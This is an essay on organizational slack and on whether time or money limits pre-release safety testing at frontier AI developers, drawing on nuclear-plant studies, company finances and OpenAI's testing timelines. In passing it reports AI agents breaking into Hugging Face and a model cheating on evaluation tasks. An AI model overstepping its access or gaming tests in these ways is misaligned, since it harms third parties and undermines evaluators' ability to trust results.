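# Time pressure and budget scarcity as limits on safety work at well-funded AI developers

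## Organizational slack and how cost-cutting reduces it

Organizational slack is the resources an organization holds beyond what its current output requires, which it can use to absorb surprises. Examples include spare staff, cash reserves, backup equipment and unscheduled hours. The term comes from 1960s research on business firms. Accident researchers adopted it later because hazardous operations such as nuclear plants and hospitals depend on reserves, which tend to shrink when managers cut costs. The idea is also relevant to companies that develop advanced AI, where safety staff work to tight deadlines even though the companies raise and spend very large sums. It is debatable whether the older account of lost slack fits these companies.

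### Definitions

Richard Cyert and James March gave the first well-known definition of slack in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a firm as a coalition of groups, such as managers, workers and shareholders, each of which needs some payment to stay in. They defined slack as the difference between the firm's resources and the "payments required to maintain the coalition". In conventional economic theory, that difference is zero in equilibrium. L. J. Bourgeois (1981) focused more on how the surplus is used, describing slack as a cushion that lets an organization adapt to internal or external pressure. *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1996) defines slack most plainly, as whatever exceeds the minimum needed to produce a given level of output.

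Slack also differs in how quickly an organization can use it. *Cut them some slack* (van de Baan, Hameleers and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard division into three forms. Unabsorbed slack is reserve money that is ready to spend. Absorbed slack is staff, training or working time beyond what daily operations require, and managers have to reorganize to free it. Potential slack is what the organization could still borrow.

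Tarcisio Saurin, a Brazilian industrial engineer, defines slack as availability minus necessity, so it can be negative. A team with ten days of checks to run and seven days to run them in has a slack of minus three days. Saurin and Werle (2017), in *A framework for the analysis of slack in socio-technical systems*, set out a method for comparing different kinds of resources on one metric. Marczyk, Saurin and colleagues (2023), in *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units*, list financial reserves, extra space, surplus materials, workers on standby, redundant equipment and generous time margins as possible forms of slack. Their figures also show how much the result depends on what is considered necessary. A patient room of 19 square metres has 90% slack against the Brazilian minimum of about 10, but less than 6% against the American minimum of 18.

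The political scientist Paul Schulman, who studied the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, distinguished control slack and conceptual slack from slack in resources. Control slack is the freedom of individuals to act without waiting for approval from above. *On the Edge* (Marcus and Nichols, 1999) describes a nuclear plant with a good deal of control slack. Employees who recognized a problem were supposed to fix it immediately, and headquarters left decisions to the people closest to the information.

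Conceptual slack is a spread of views within an organization about how its technology works and might fail. Psych Safety, a website that summarizes safety research, traces the idea through a 1999 paper by Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, who argue that these differing views guard against overly simple explanations. For example, according to slides published by the Finnish transport agency Traficom, people at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor deduced every way the plant could fail.

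### Why slack protects

Slack helps keep small disturbances from spreading. *Cut Your Company's Fat but Keep Some Slack*, published in strategy+business, gives the example of a road that is 85% full. It has room for every car as long as they all travel at the same speed, but if one driver speeds up and then brakes, everyone behind has to brake too and traffic stops. The article also describes a hospital whose operating rooms ran at full capacity and which was advised to leave one unused. An empty room can take an emergency that would otherwise push back a day of scheduled operations. The Drucker Forum's *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management* explains that factory stockpiles similarly let production continue until somebody solves a minor supply problem, so trouble in one department does not immediately spread to the next.

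Slack also gives people room to notice and correct errors. For Marcus and Nichols, this means having enough staff to track problems, analyse them and prepare for the likely ones. A plant without such staff can respond to events only after they happen.

Relatively few studies measure the protective effect of slack directly. van de Baan and colleagues looked for it in the annual reports of Dutch general and academic hospitals from 2017 to 2021, covering 342 hospital-years, with the COVID-19 pandemic as the shock. The pandemic raised staff absenteeism, but by less at hospitals with larger financial reserves or more capacity to borrow. The researchers had reasoned that hospitals could use money to hire extra staff or raise pay when under pressure. They also found a U-shaped relationship between staffing levels and turnover, with more departures at both very low and very high staffing levels.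 Absenteeism is only indirectly related to patient safety, so the study supports the general idea that slack acts as a buffer more than any claim about accidents.

More slack is not always better. Nohria and Gulati, using data from 264 departments of two multinational corporations, argued that too much slack harms innovation just as too little does, because it encourages experiments but weakens discipline over them. In safety work, the worry is that workers may trust extra barriers too much and become complacent. Marczyk and colleagues add that slack can hide waste. They cite a hospital ward that needed two automated medicine cabinets only because demand bunched at certain hours. Once staff evened out the demand, one cabinet was enough. Such cases make slack harder to defend, because some capacity that looks idle really is unneeded and a manager cannot easily tell which part.

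### The usual course of cost-cutting

Organizations begin to lose slack when managers have a cost target to meet. Managers work backward from a fixed budget and ask what they can do without, and spare capacity is the natural candidate because on an ordinary day it produces nothing visible. strategy+business describes an administrative assistant who was not always busy because he stayed available for tasks at short notice. The department reorganizes so that three people share him, and the new arrangement looks like a success in the office's time-use data. It would look like one whether or not the change was wise, because the data record his busy hours but not the urgent requests he can no longer take on.

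Cutting slack usually causes no immediate harm, because slack matters only when something goes wrong, and serious failures are rare even where margins are poor. Marcus and Nichols cite an old estimate from manufacturing of 300 incidents without injury and 29 with minor injuries for each one with serious consequences. They also cite the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's point that signals of approaching danger tend to be weaker and more ambiguous than those of financial trouble. The savings appear in the accounts within months, but the thinner margin may go unnoticed for years.

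After a round of cuts, the lower level of resources becomes normal, and the next cost target starts from there. This can continue without anyone deciding to run an unsafe organization, because each round looks like the previous one, which did no visible harm. But each round also leaves fewer resources to absorb the next surprise.

Programmes to remove waste can reduce slack even when managers carry them out in good faith. Saurin (2017), in *Removing Waste While Preserving Slack*, warns that lean production, a management method built around eliminating waste, can use up the slack that a complex system needs to handle unexpected variation. *To Uncertainty and Beyond*, a study of how hospitals cope with changing conditions, concludes that years of efficiency reforms had taken away much of hospitals' flexibility and left them unable to adapt in the pandemic.

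Well-known accidents fit the pattern. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, according to Marcus and Nichols, NASA cut quality control staff at its Marshall centre from 615 to 88. Before the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the company eliminated the jobs of nine senior safety officials. At the Bhopal chemical plant, which had lost money three years in a row, at least seven backup systems were not working. These examples are weak evidence on their own, because they were found by looking for cuts that preceded disasters, and many organizations cut staff without a disaster.

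A better test follows many plants over time, as Marcus and other colleagues had done for 74 American nuclear plants between 1980 and 1985. They found that a low return on assets in one period preceded more "significant events" in the next. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses that label for problems such as degraded safety equipment, complicated shutdowns and unplanned releases of radioactivity. Marcus and Nichols urge caution about the result because the analysis had many variables for so few plants.

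### Two nuclear plants under a tighter budget

Marcus and Nichols studied how budget cuts affected two American nuclear facilities, which they gave invented names. Industry experts regarded Medallion Juncture as one of the few world-class facilities in the 1980s, while Peninsula Haven was among the most troubled in the country. The two had the same reactor technology and had started producing power at about the same time. The researchers interviewed 24 members of the management teams in 1992 and 1994, read documents, wrote a history of each site, and had people at the facilities check the histories. They then compared each facility before and after a period of budget cuts.

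Before the cuts, staff at Medallion Juncture worked to anticipate problems. They examined all major components every five years and gave parts extra maintenance even when the vendor said it was unnecessary. More than 40 people worked in training. Peninsula Haven mostly reacted to problems. Its employees handled tasks as they arose, and its managers bought one programme after another from consultants but did little to follow through on them.

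Then both had to become cheaper producers. At Medallion Juncture, managers reviewed spending every month and had to cut the budget by as much as 4% while keeping essential systems going. Interviewees reported larger changes than that figure would suggest. Staff began to lose the habit of finding problems before they became serious. System engineers had more to do and were no longer sure they could be as watchful as before. During one refuelling shutdown, which managers had scheduled as one of the shortest in the facility's history, unexpected work kept emerging and staff had to make decisions on the spot. The regulator sent in a special investigation team. Management responded with more supervision, procedures and paperwork, so the plant, which had once given its employees wide freedom to act, lost some of its control slack too.

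Peninsula Haven, which had less margin to begin with, cut back further. It reduced the number of senior reactor operators and the time they had for retraining, and it gave preventive maintenance a low priority. During a shutdown, equipment in one reactor was severely damaged. Earlier studies had warned that the operator error involved was possible, and the facility had promised to address the problem but had not done so.

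Marcus and Nichols conclude that with fewer resources the stronger plant became more like the weaker one, anticipating fewer problems and repairing more after they occurred. Their evidence covers only two sites and rests on what managers remembered and believed. The budget was also not the only thing that changed, since Medallion Juncture's equipment and workforce were both ageing. Neither plant had a catastrophe. The study provides good evidence of how a cut can change daily practice but little indication of how much danger a cut of a given size creates.

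Higher spending was also part of the remedy in this industry. An organization that has lost slack through budget cuts can try to restore some of it by spending more. Plants on the regulator's watch list, those it suspected of the worst safety problems, raised their average spending on operations and maintenance by 77% in the second half of the 1980s, compared with 36% at other plants.

### Time as a form of slack

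The budget cut at Medallion Juncture left its engineers short of time to look. *In praise of slack: Time is of the essence* (Lawson, 2001) counts hours and staff as slack if managers do not continually judge them by their short-term efficiency. By this definition, an hour can be paid for, staffed and scheduled without being slack, if someone will ask at the end what it produced.

Others count time in more practical ways. *Advancing the argument for validity of the Alberta Context Tool* examines a questionnaire for care workers that measures slack in staff, space and time, where time means the time to do something extra for patients. Saurin notes that lean production already manages slack in the form of time and inventories. None of these writers had to consider an organization with plenty of money and hardly any time. In most of their cases, money and time shrink together because employers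 have to pay for staff hours.

### The argument about AI developers

That separation of time from money is what the argument about AI proposes. It concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and above all their pre-release testing, the evaluation of a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before they offer it to users. It runs as follows:

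1. In the classic cases, organizations lost slack because they cut costs.
2. Frontier developers have ample money, so a larger budget would do little for their safety work.
3. What they lack is calendar time for testing a model and correcting what the tests find.
4. Rivals cause this shortage by releasing new models so often.
5. Money cannot buy the time back.
6. Theories of accidents that assume scarce money therefore need revision.

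Any of these steps could be wrong even if the others are right. If more staff or computing power could shorten the tests, the shortage of time would really be a shortage of spending, and the older theories would apply largely unchanged. If developers set their own deadlines, their managers can fix the problem and rivals matter less. A rich company also doesn't necessarily have a well-funded safety team. Marcus and Nichols made a similar objection to research on airlines, which had found more accidents at less profitable carriers and had assumed, without direct evidence, that the profitable ones were spending their money on equipment and maintenance.

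## Whether money is a binding constraint at AI developers

Frontier developers may be rich, but the argument holds only if extra money would make little difference to their safety work. Economists treat this as a question of which constraint binds, meaning which limit would improve the result if it were relaxed. A constraint's shadow price is how much the result improves when the limit is relaxed by one unit, so a constraint that does not bind has a shadow price of zero.

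### A worked example

Suppose a developer has set aside $10 million to test a new model and has three weeks before release. Because it has a limited number of qualified testers, it can spend at most $0.5 million a week, or $1.5 million in total. Adding another million to the budget would not increase testing, so the shadow price of money is zero. Time is the binding constraint, since one more week would allow a third more testing.

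Now suppose the developer has only $1 million. The money runs out after two weeks, so the testers can do nothing in the third. Money is then the binding constraint, because an extra week would add no testing, while an extra $0.5 million would pay for the third week and increase testing by half.

If a week of testing costs $0.5 million, the number of weeks of testing is the smaller of T and B/0.5, where T is the number of weeks available and B is the budget in millions of dollars. With three weeks available, the budget limits testing only if it is below $1.5 million. Cutting the budget from $10 million to $2 million therefore doesn't reduce testing, but cutting it further to $1 million reduces testing by a third.

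The example rests on several assumptions that are disputed at real companies. The $10 million belongs to the testing team, whereas published accounts cover the whole company's money. The weekly limit might rise if the developer hired more testers, so more spending might reduce the time needed. The developer might also have chosen a date three weeks away because it needed income from the new model, in which case a shortage of money would have caused the shortage of time.

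### What the companies have

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the best-documented finances of the AI start-ups. On 26 October 2026 it filed a prospectus, which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times that of the same period in 2025 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for notes that investors could convert into shares, because the recorded cost of the notes rose with the company's value. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations generated $3.9 billion in cash.

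Anthropic had also raised far more than it had spent. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company listed its shares on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion.

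OpenAI is privately held, so fewer of its figures come from the company itself. It said it ended the third quarter of 2026 with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The phrase "on its balance sheet" does not specify how much of the sum is cash. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put annualized revenue at close to $50 billion at the same date, a measure that combines subscription revenue with a yearly projection of recent usage.

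Unnamed sources and leaked documents supply most of the rest, and they describe a weaker position:

- Annualized revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November, and one person told the Journal that this was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook.
- Third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and the operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relays press accounts of a presentation to investors. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of $567 million.
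- OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which passes on a report by The Information.

If the forecast is right and OpenAI can spend most of the $130 billion, the company could cover about three years of such outflows without raising more money.

Google and Meta don't depend on AI models for their income. For 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent, reported about $403 billion in revenue and about $91 billion in capital spending, much of it on data centres and chips. Meta reported about $201 billion in revenue and $72 billion in capital spending. Even so, both have looked for outside money. Meta was aiming to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*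 (2026). Google was also seeking new funds for data centres, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

Unlike the developer with $1 million, each of these companies could pay for several more weeks of testing out of its reserves. Delaying a release could cost much more than the testing itself. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. If a late release reduced sales by a hypothetical 5%, each week of delay would cost about $65 million, or 130 times the weekly spending in the worked example.

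### The case that money is the deeper constraint

Some observers accept these figures but don't think they show that money is plentiful, because the companies have committed to spend much more than they hold. OpenAI has agreed to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and its $130 billion would cover about a sixth of that. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments depend on what they include. Yeni Şafak reports at least $417 billion in firm commitments since late 2025. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which includes agreements that are still conditional. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the largest figure, $900.9 billion for long-term purchases and leases, about half of it due through 2030. Anthropic warned investors that it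 would owe the firm commitments whatever happened to its business.

A company in this position needs either fast-growing sales or new investors, and OpenAI's recent experience suggests it cannot count on investors indefinitely. The company cut back its latest funding round and lowered the valuation it sought. Some of its investors told the Journal they had become more concerned about its financial health. The first stage of the round brought in $11 billion, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg. That is about a quarter of the cash OpenAI reportedly expected to use in 2026.

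Sales, in turn, depend on new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its filing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Models that anyone can download for free trailed the best commercial ones by only about four months, and the price of processing text had fallen 97% since the end of 2024, so an ageing model loses income quickly. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled, which people familiar with the matter blamed largely on the weak reception of its successor, GPT-6.2.

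Stock-market listings may increase the pressure. Mills (2026) argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, money that developers will have to recover by staying ahead of competitors. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own AI research.

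On this view, the release date is a financial decision. The testing team may have all the money it can use and still have only three weeks, because the company's income, obligations and next share sale depend on the new model coming out. Money is then still the underlying constraint, but it limits safety work by limiting the time available. Making the company less dependent on its next model might give the testers more time, which a larger testing budget would not.

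The argument is plausible, but it combines two pressures that can exist separately. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several reasons why companies take less care than they should. Among them are financial distress, in which tight budgets or the wish to survive distort decisions, and competition, including a race for market share. A company with no financial worries can still hurry to keep its customers. If financial need is the main cause of the hurry, companies with more secure finances should hurry less.

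Google offers a rough test of whether the need for cash drives the pace of development, since advertising pays for much of what it does. It still competes closely with the two start-ups, and none of the three has kept the leading paid model for long, which counts against the idea. The test is imperfect because Google is also raising money and has a search business to defend.

Anthropic's recent delays are harder to interpret. On 30 November, 11 days after its listing, the company announced that it was postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. The new money may have made it easier to wait, but the prospectus had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month to protect models against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). OpenAI's losses are much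 larger, yet it also paused some of its most advanced training in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

OpenAI has also postponed its listing until 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety concerns, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Sceptics in Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, another Journal report, suggest that the high cost of computing gave both OpenAI and Anthropic financial reasons to wait. Because the motive is disputed, the postponement is poor evidence for either side.

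Shareholders also have less formal power over Anthropic than over most listed companies. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money later. The company was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading and around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In early December, after the six-week delay had become public, the shares traded 45% above their listing price. Investors did not obviously punish the delay, though a few days of trading are weak evidence.

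Financial need probably adds to the hurry, with the strongest evidence at OpenAI, but it is less clear that need is the original cause. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. That reason concerns rivals and would apply even to a company with no debts.

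### What safety teams receive

A safety team has only the staff, compute and time that managers assign to it, so a developer with $130 billion could still give its testers the $1 million budget from the worked example.

Little is public about what share of AI developers' staff work on safety. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. By 30 November, it had moved dozens of technical employees to work on security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions). It was also moving more than 100 others, about 2% of its September workforce. The first group came mainly from the teams that train models and run them for customers. These figures don't show how many people already worked on safety.

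The only compute figure from a developer itself comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers a single week and excludes the compute that serves customers, so safety's share of the company's total compute would be smaller. Anthropic adds in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect such numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down together. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor the numbers.

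Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If safety had taken 6% of all that spending, it would have cost about $540 million. The true amount was probably well below that, because much of the spending went to serving customers. Anthropic could plainly have afforded to double safety compute for another half-year at the same prices, since this would have cost less than 0.5% of the $131 billion it had on hand.

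### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023, when it set up a team on what it called superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured up to that date, to be used over four years.

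Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Later that month Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and that its leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for processors. Leike and the unnamed sources both described a shortage of compute, but only the unnamed sources said that OpenAI had broken its promise outright. The wording also made the promise hard to check, since OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured or how much the team should receive each year.

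OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure since then for the share of its compute that goes to alignment research. In August 2026, Constantin reported OpenAI's statement that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs. That matches the percentage in the earlier promise, but it is not evidence that OpenAI kept it, because monitoring means watching what models do as they train and work, and does not replace research into making them trustworthy. OpenAI was still willing to accept a large increase in compute costs for safety after its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July.

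### Money, chips or priority

A company that refuses a safety team's request for compute might lack the money to buy more, be unable to obtain the chips, or prefer to use its chips for something else. Given the sums above, lack of money is the least likely reason for Anthropic to refuse a small increase. OpenAI reports similar reserves but has less room to increase spending because it is using up cash so quickly.

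A shortage of chips is a more plausible constraint over short periods. Developers have to book much of their computing capacity years in advance, before they know how much customers will use. A researcher who needs more chips next week can get them only by taking them from another team or from customers. Over several years, a shortage of chips is harder to distinguish from a shortage of money, because a developer can order more capacity if it can afford the commitment.

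Once a developer's total resources are fixed, the safety team's share depends on the developer's priorities. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Capability research makes AI models more powerful, while safety research builds knowledge that reduces later danger. A regulator in the model seeks to minimize the total risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed.

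Extra compute for safety can come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to develop but makes customers wait longer for better models. How much customers would gain from the finished technology determines which choice makes them lose less. If that gain is above a certain threshold, they lose less when all the extra compute comes from customer use. Below the threshold, some should come from capability research as well.

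Gan then uses his baseline assumptions to calculate the effect of giving safety work more of the customers' compute early on and less later. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this policy lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the policy lowers it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. The model is more useful for showing that safety teams could gain much more compute without any change to the release schedule. If so, compute can be a binding constraint on safety work alongside time.

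A rich company may still give safety a low priority for economic reasons. Trout argues that developers underinvest in safety research because they must pay large costs upfront, while others share the benefits. Compute used to serve customers brings in revenue immediately, so moving it to safety would cost a company that revenue as well as the price of the chips. OpenAI might find this particularly hard while its sales are below target.

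The evidence still suggests that developers' priorities limit safety work more than a lack of money does. Anthropic moved more than 100 people from other jobs to safety work, and OpenAI accepted the cost of more monitoring soon after a serious incident. In the worked example, the weekly limit of $0.5 million would therefore be partly a management decision, because managers could raise it by giving the testers some of the staff and chips now used to train new models or serve customers.

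## How much time developers allow for testing before release

The three weeks of testing in the worked example were hypothetical. Real testing periods are harder to establish than the companies' finances, because developers report what their tests found but seldom how long the tests took. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and comes from journalists' anonymous sources, company documents and the outside groups that test its models.

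### The steps of pre-release testing

Developers describe their tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty, alignment and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which accompanied those two models in April 2025, covers similar ground. The work falls roughly into five steps:

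1. Staff choose or write the tests, recruit experts and rehearse.
2. Software sends the model large sets of prompts, and another program grades the answers. This shows how often the model helps with harmful requests, invents facts or gives in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals.
3. Specialists test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Some of these tests require fine-tuning, which is extra training on a special dataset, to find out what a determined user could get from the model.
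4. Outsiders look for what the developer missed. For o3, OpenAI had red teamers, people who try to provoke bad behaviour, compare answers from several unnamed models and pick the least safe.
5. A committee reviews the results and advises the company's leaders. If it finds a serious problem, staff have to fix it and repeat some of the tests.

Developers can prepare for testing before they have a model. They can begin automated tests, capability tests and red teaming on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training ends. But further training can change how the model behaves, so they have to repeat at least some tests on the finished version. They can do the final review only after they have those results.

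A team can prepare for tests before it receives the model, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o in spring 2024. According to a July 2024 Washington Post report, carried by the Sun Journal, the team began rehearsing a few weeks before the launch so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It also arranged for human evaluators to be ready in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team still had to fit the tests between the model's arrival and its launch.

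### How often new models appear

The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 standard tests into an index of how capable a model is. It counted 17 models that took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Before February 2024, GPT-4 had led for 352 days. The longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

These figures exaggerate how often one company overtakes another. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a new leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error or both models come from the same developer. GPT-5's 61 days in first place ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0. OpenAI's o1 had similarly replaced its own o1-mini, so OpenAI held first place for 194 consecutive days. GPT-4 may also be a poor baseline. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out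 that the chart partly reflects how unusual GPT-4 was at its launch, as well as how much competition has grown since.

The time between a developer's own releases is more relevant to its testers. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, with three numbered versions in between. The gaps between consecutive releases ranged from four to nine weeks and averaged seven.

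NDTV reports that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 16 new models from ten Chinese companies in September 2026. NDTV itself counted at least 10 to 12 from the large American developers that month, including variants and updates, many of which would not need a full set of new tests.

A developer that releases a model every seven weeks can spend longer than seven weeks testing each one, because it can test several at once. If each test took 26 weeks, the developer would have an average of about 3.7 models under test at any time (26 divided by seven). It would need more testers, and each model would be about half a year old when it reached customers. Free models are only about four months behind, so a model held back that long might offer paying customers little advantage over them.

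### GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI gave testers up to six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests, according to a person quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A test lasting a few weeks could have missed them. But later teams already knew about those capabilities and could look for them immediately, so not every later model necessarily needs at least two months of testing.

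OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a single week to meet a launch date in May 2024, according to three people who spoke to The Washington Post anonymously for fear of retaliation. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A representative of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed the timing. He said a week was long enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the schedule had been "squeezed" and that the team didn't want to repeat it. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

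The account is fairly strong evidence that the test was rushed, because a company representative confirmed the main fact. It is weaker evidence that the rush made testers miss a danger, because even the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, including the upcoming o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says the period was sometimes less than a week. The Financial Times had eight sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). A person involved in testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Many outlets repeated the story, all relying on the same eight people.

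*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the people who complained about too little time for testing also complained about too few resources. Testing whether a model can be fine-tuned for dangerous uses, for example, takes custom datasets, computing and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had run this kind of test only on older, less capable models. A longer schedule would not have been enough if nobody had paid for the datasets and experts. The report therefore supports the claim that testers were short of time, but not the claim that time was all they lacked.

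The six-month figure covers the whole period in which OpenAI tested GPT-4, while the figure of a few days covers the time particular testers had with a new model, so the two are not directly comparable. At least one outside group had o3 for longer.

### What outside testers have had since 2025

That group was METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. According to OpenAI's system card, METR's work on o3 and o4-mini lasted 15 days, while The Decoder puts it at three weeks. METR reported at the time that it had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025. It had four weeks for GPT-5, which was released that August. Its access therefore lengthened during 2025 but remained much shorter than the six months for GPT-4.

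METR said it tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in steps), in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. It expected that more effort would produce higher scores. A test for dangerous capabilities can wrongly reassure people if the testers have not found out how to get the model's best performance.

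METR's more recent reports describe different limits. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, METR could not complete an exact comparison of different scaffolds during the assessment, which it attributed to infrastructure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided, including the final checkpoint, the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It doesn't say how long METR had access. METR considered its measurement unreliable because the model cheated on so many tasks.

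The table shows what is known about outside testers' access to OpenAI's models. "Not given" means the developer or tester described the access without saying how long it lasted.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Length of access or work | Version | Did time limit the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week | Earlier checkpoint | Unclear |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (The Decoder) | Earlier checkpoints | Yes, according to METR |
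| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Apollo Research, which tests for deception | Not given | Early checkpoints and final candidates | OpenAI's summary mentions no time limit |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Not given | Early checkpoints and final candidates, plus early safeguards | Unclear |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks | Unclear, but with reasoning | Unclear |
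| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Unclear | Released model and an earlier checkpoint | One comparison incomplete, for infrastructure reasons |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not given | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | METR blamed cheating |

If a tester doesn't mention a shortage of time, that is only weak evidence that it had enough. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

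Many models have no such report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluation reports from 2025 but only two from the first nine months of 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Between February and June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released at least eight other models that are not on the list. METR has begun to assess developers' risks over set periods, such as February to March 2026, instead of only when a model comes out. It also reviews developers' own risk reports, sometimes after the model's release. METR's *Featured Research* dates its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 to 12 March 2026, five weeks after the model came out. A review that late can still lead to new safeguards, but it can't affect the original decision to release.

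The evidence for a shortage of testing time is strongest for OpenAI in 2024 and early 2025, when both insiders and METR described such a shortage. The public evidence for 2026 is too thin to show whether testing periods have become longer or shorter. Developers delayed some releases that year, which suggests that the schedule is not completely rigid.

### What automated tests can replace

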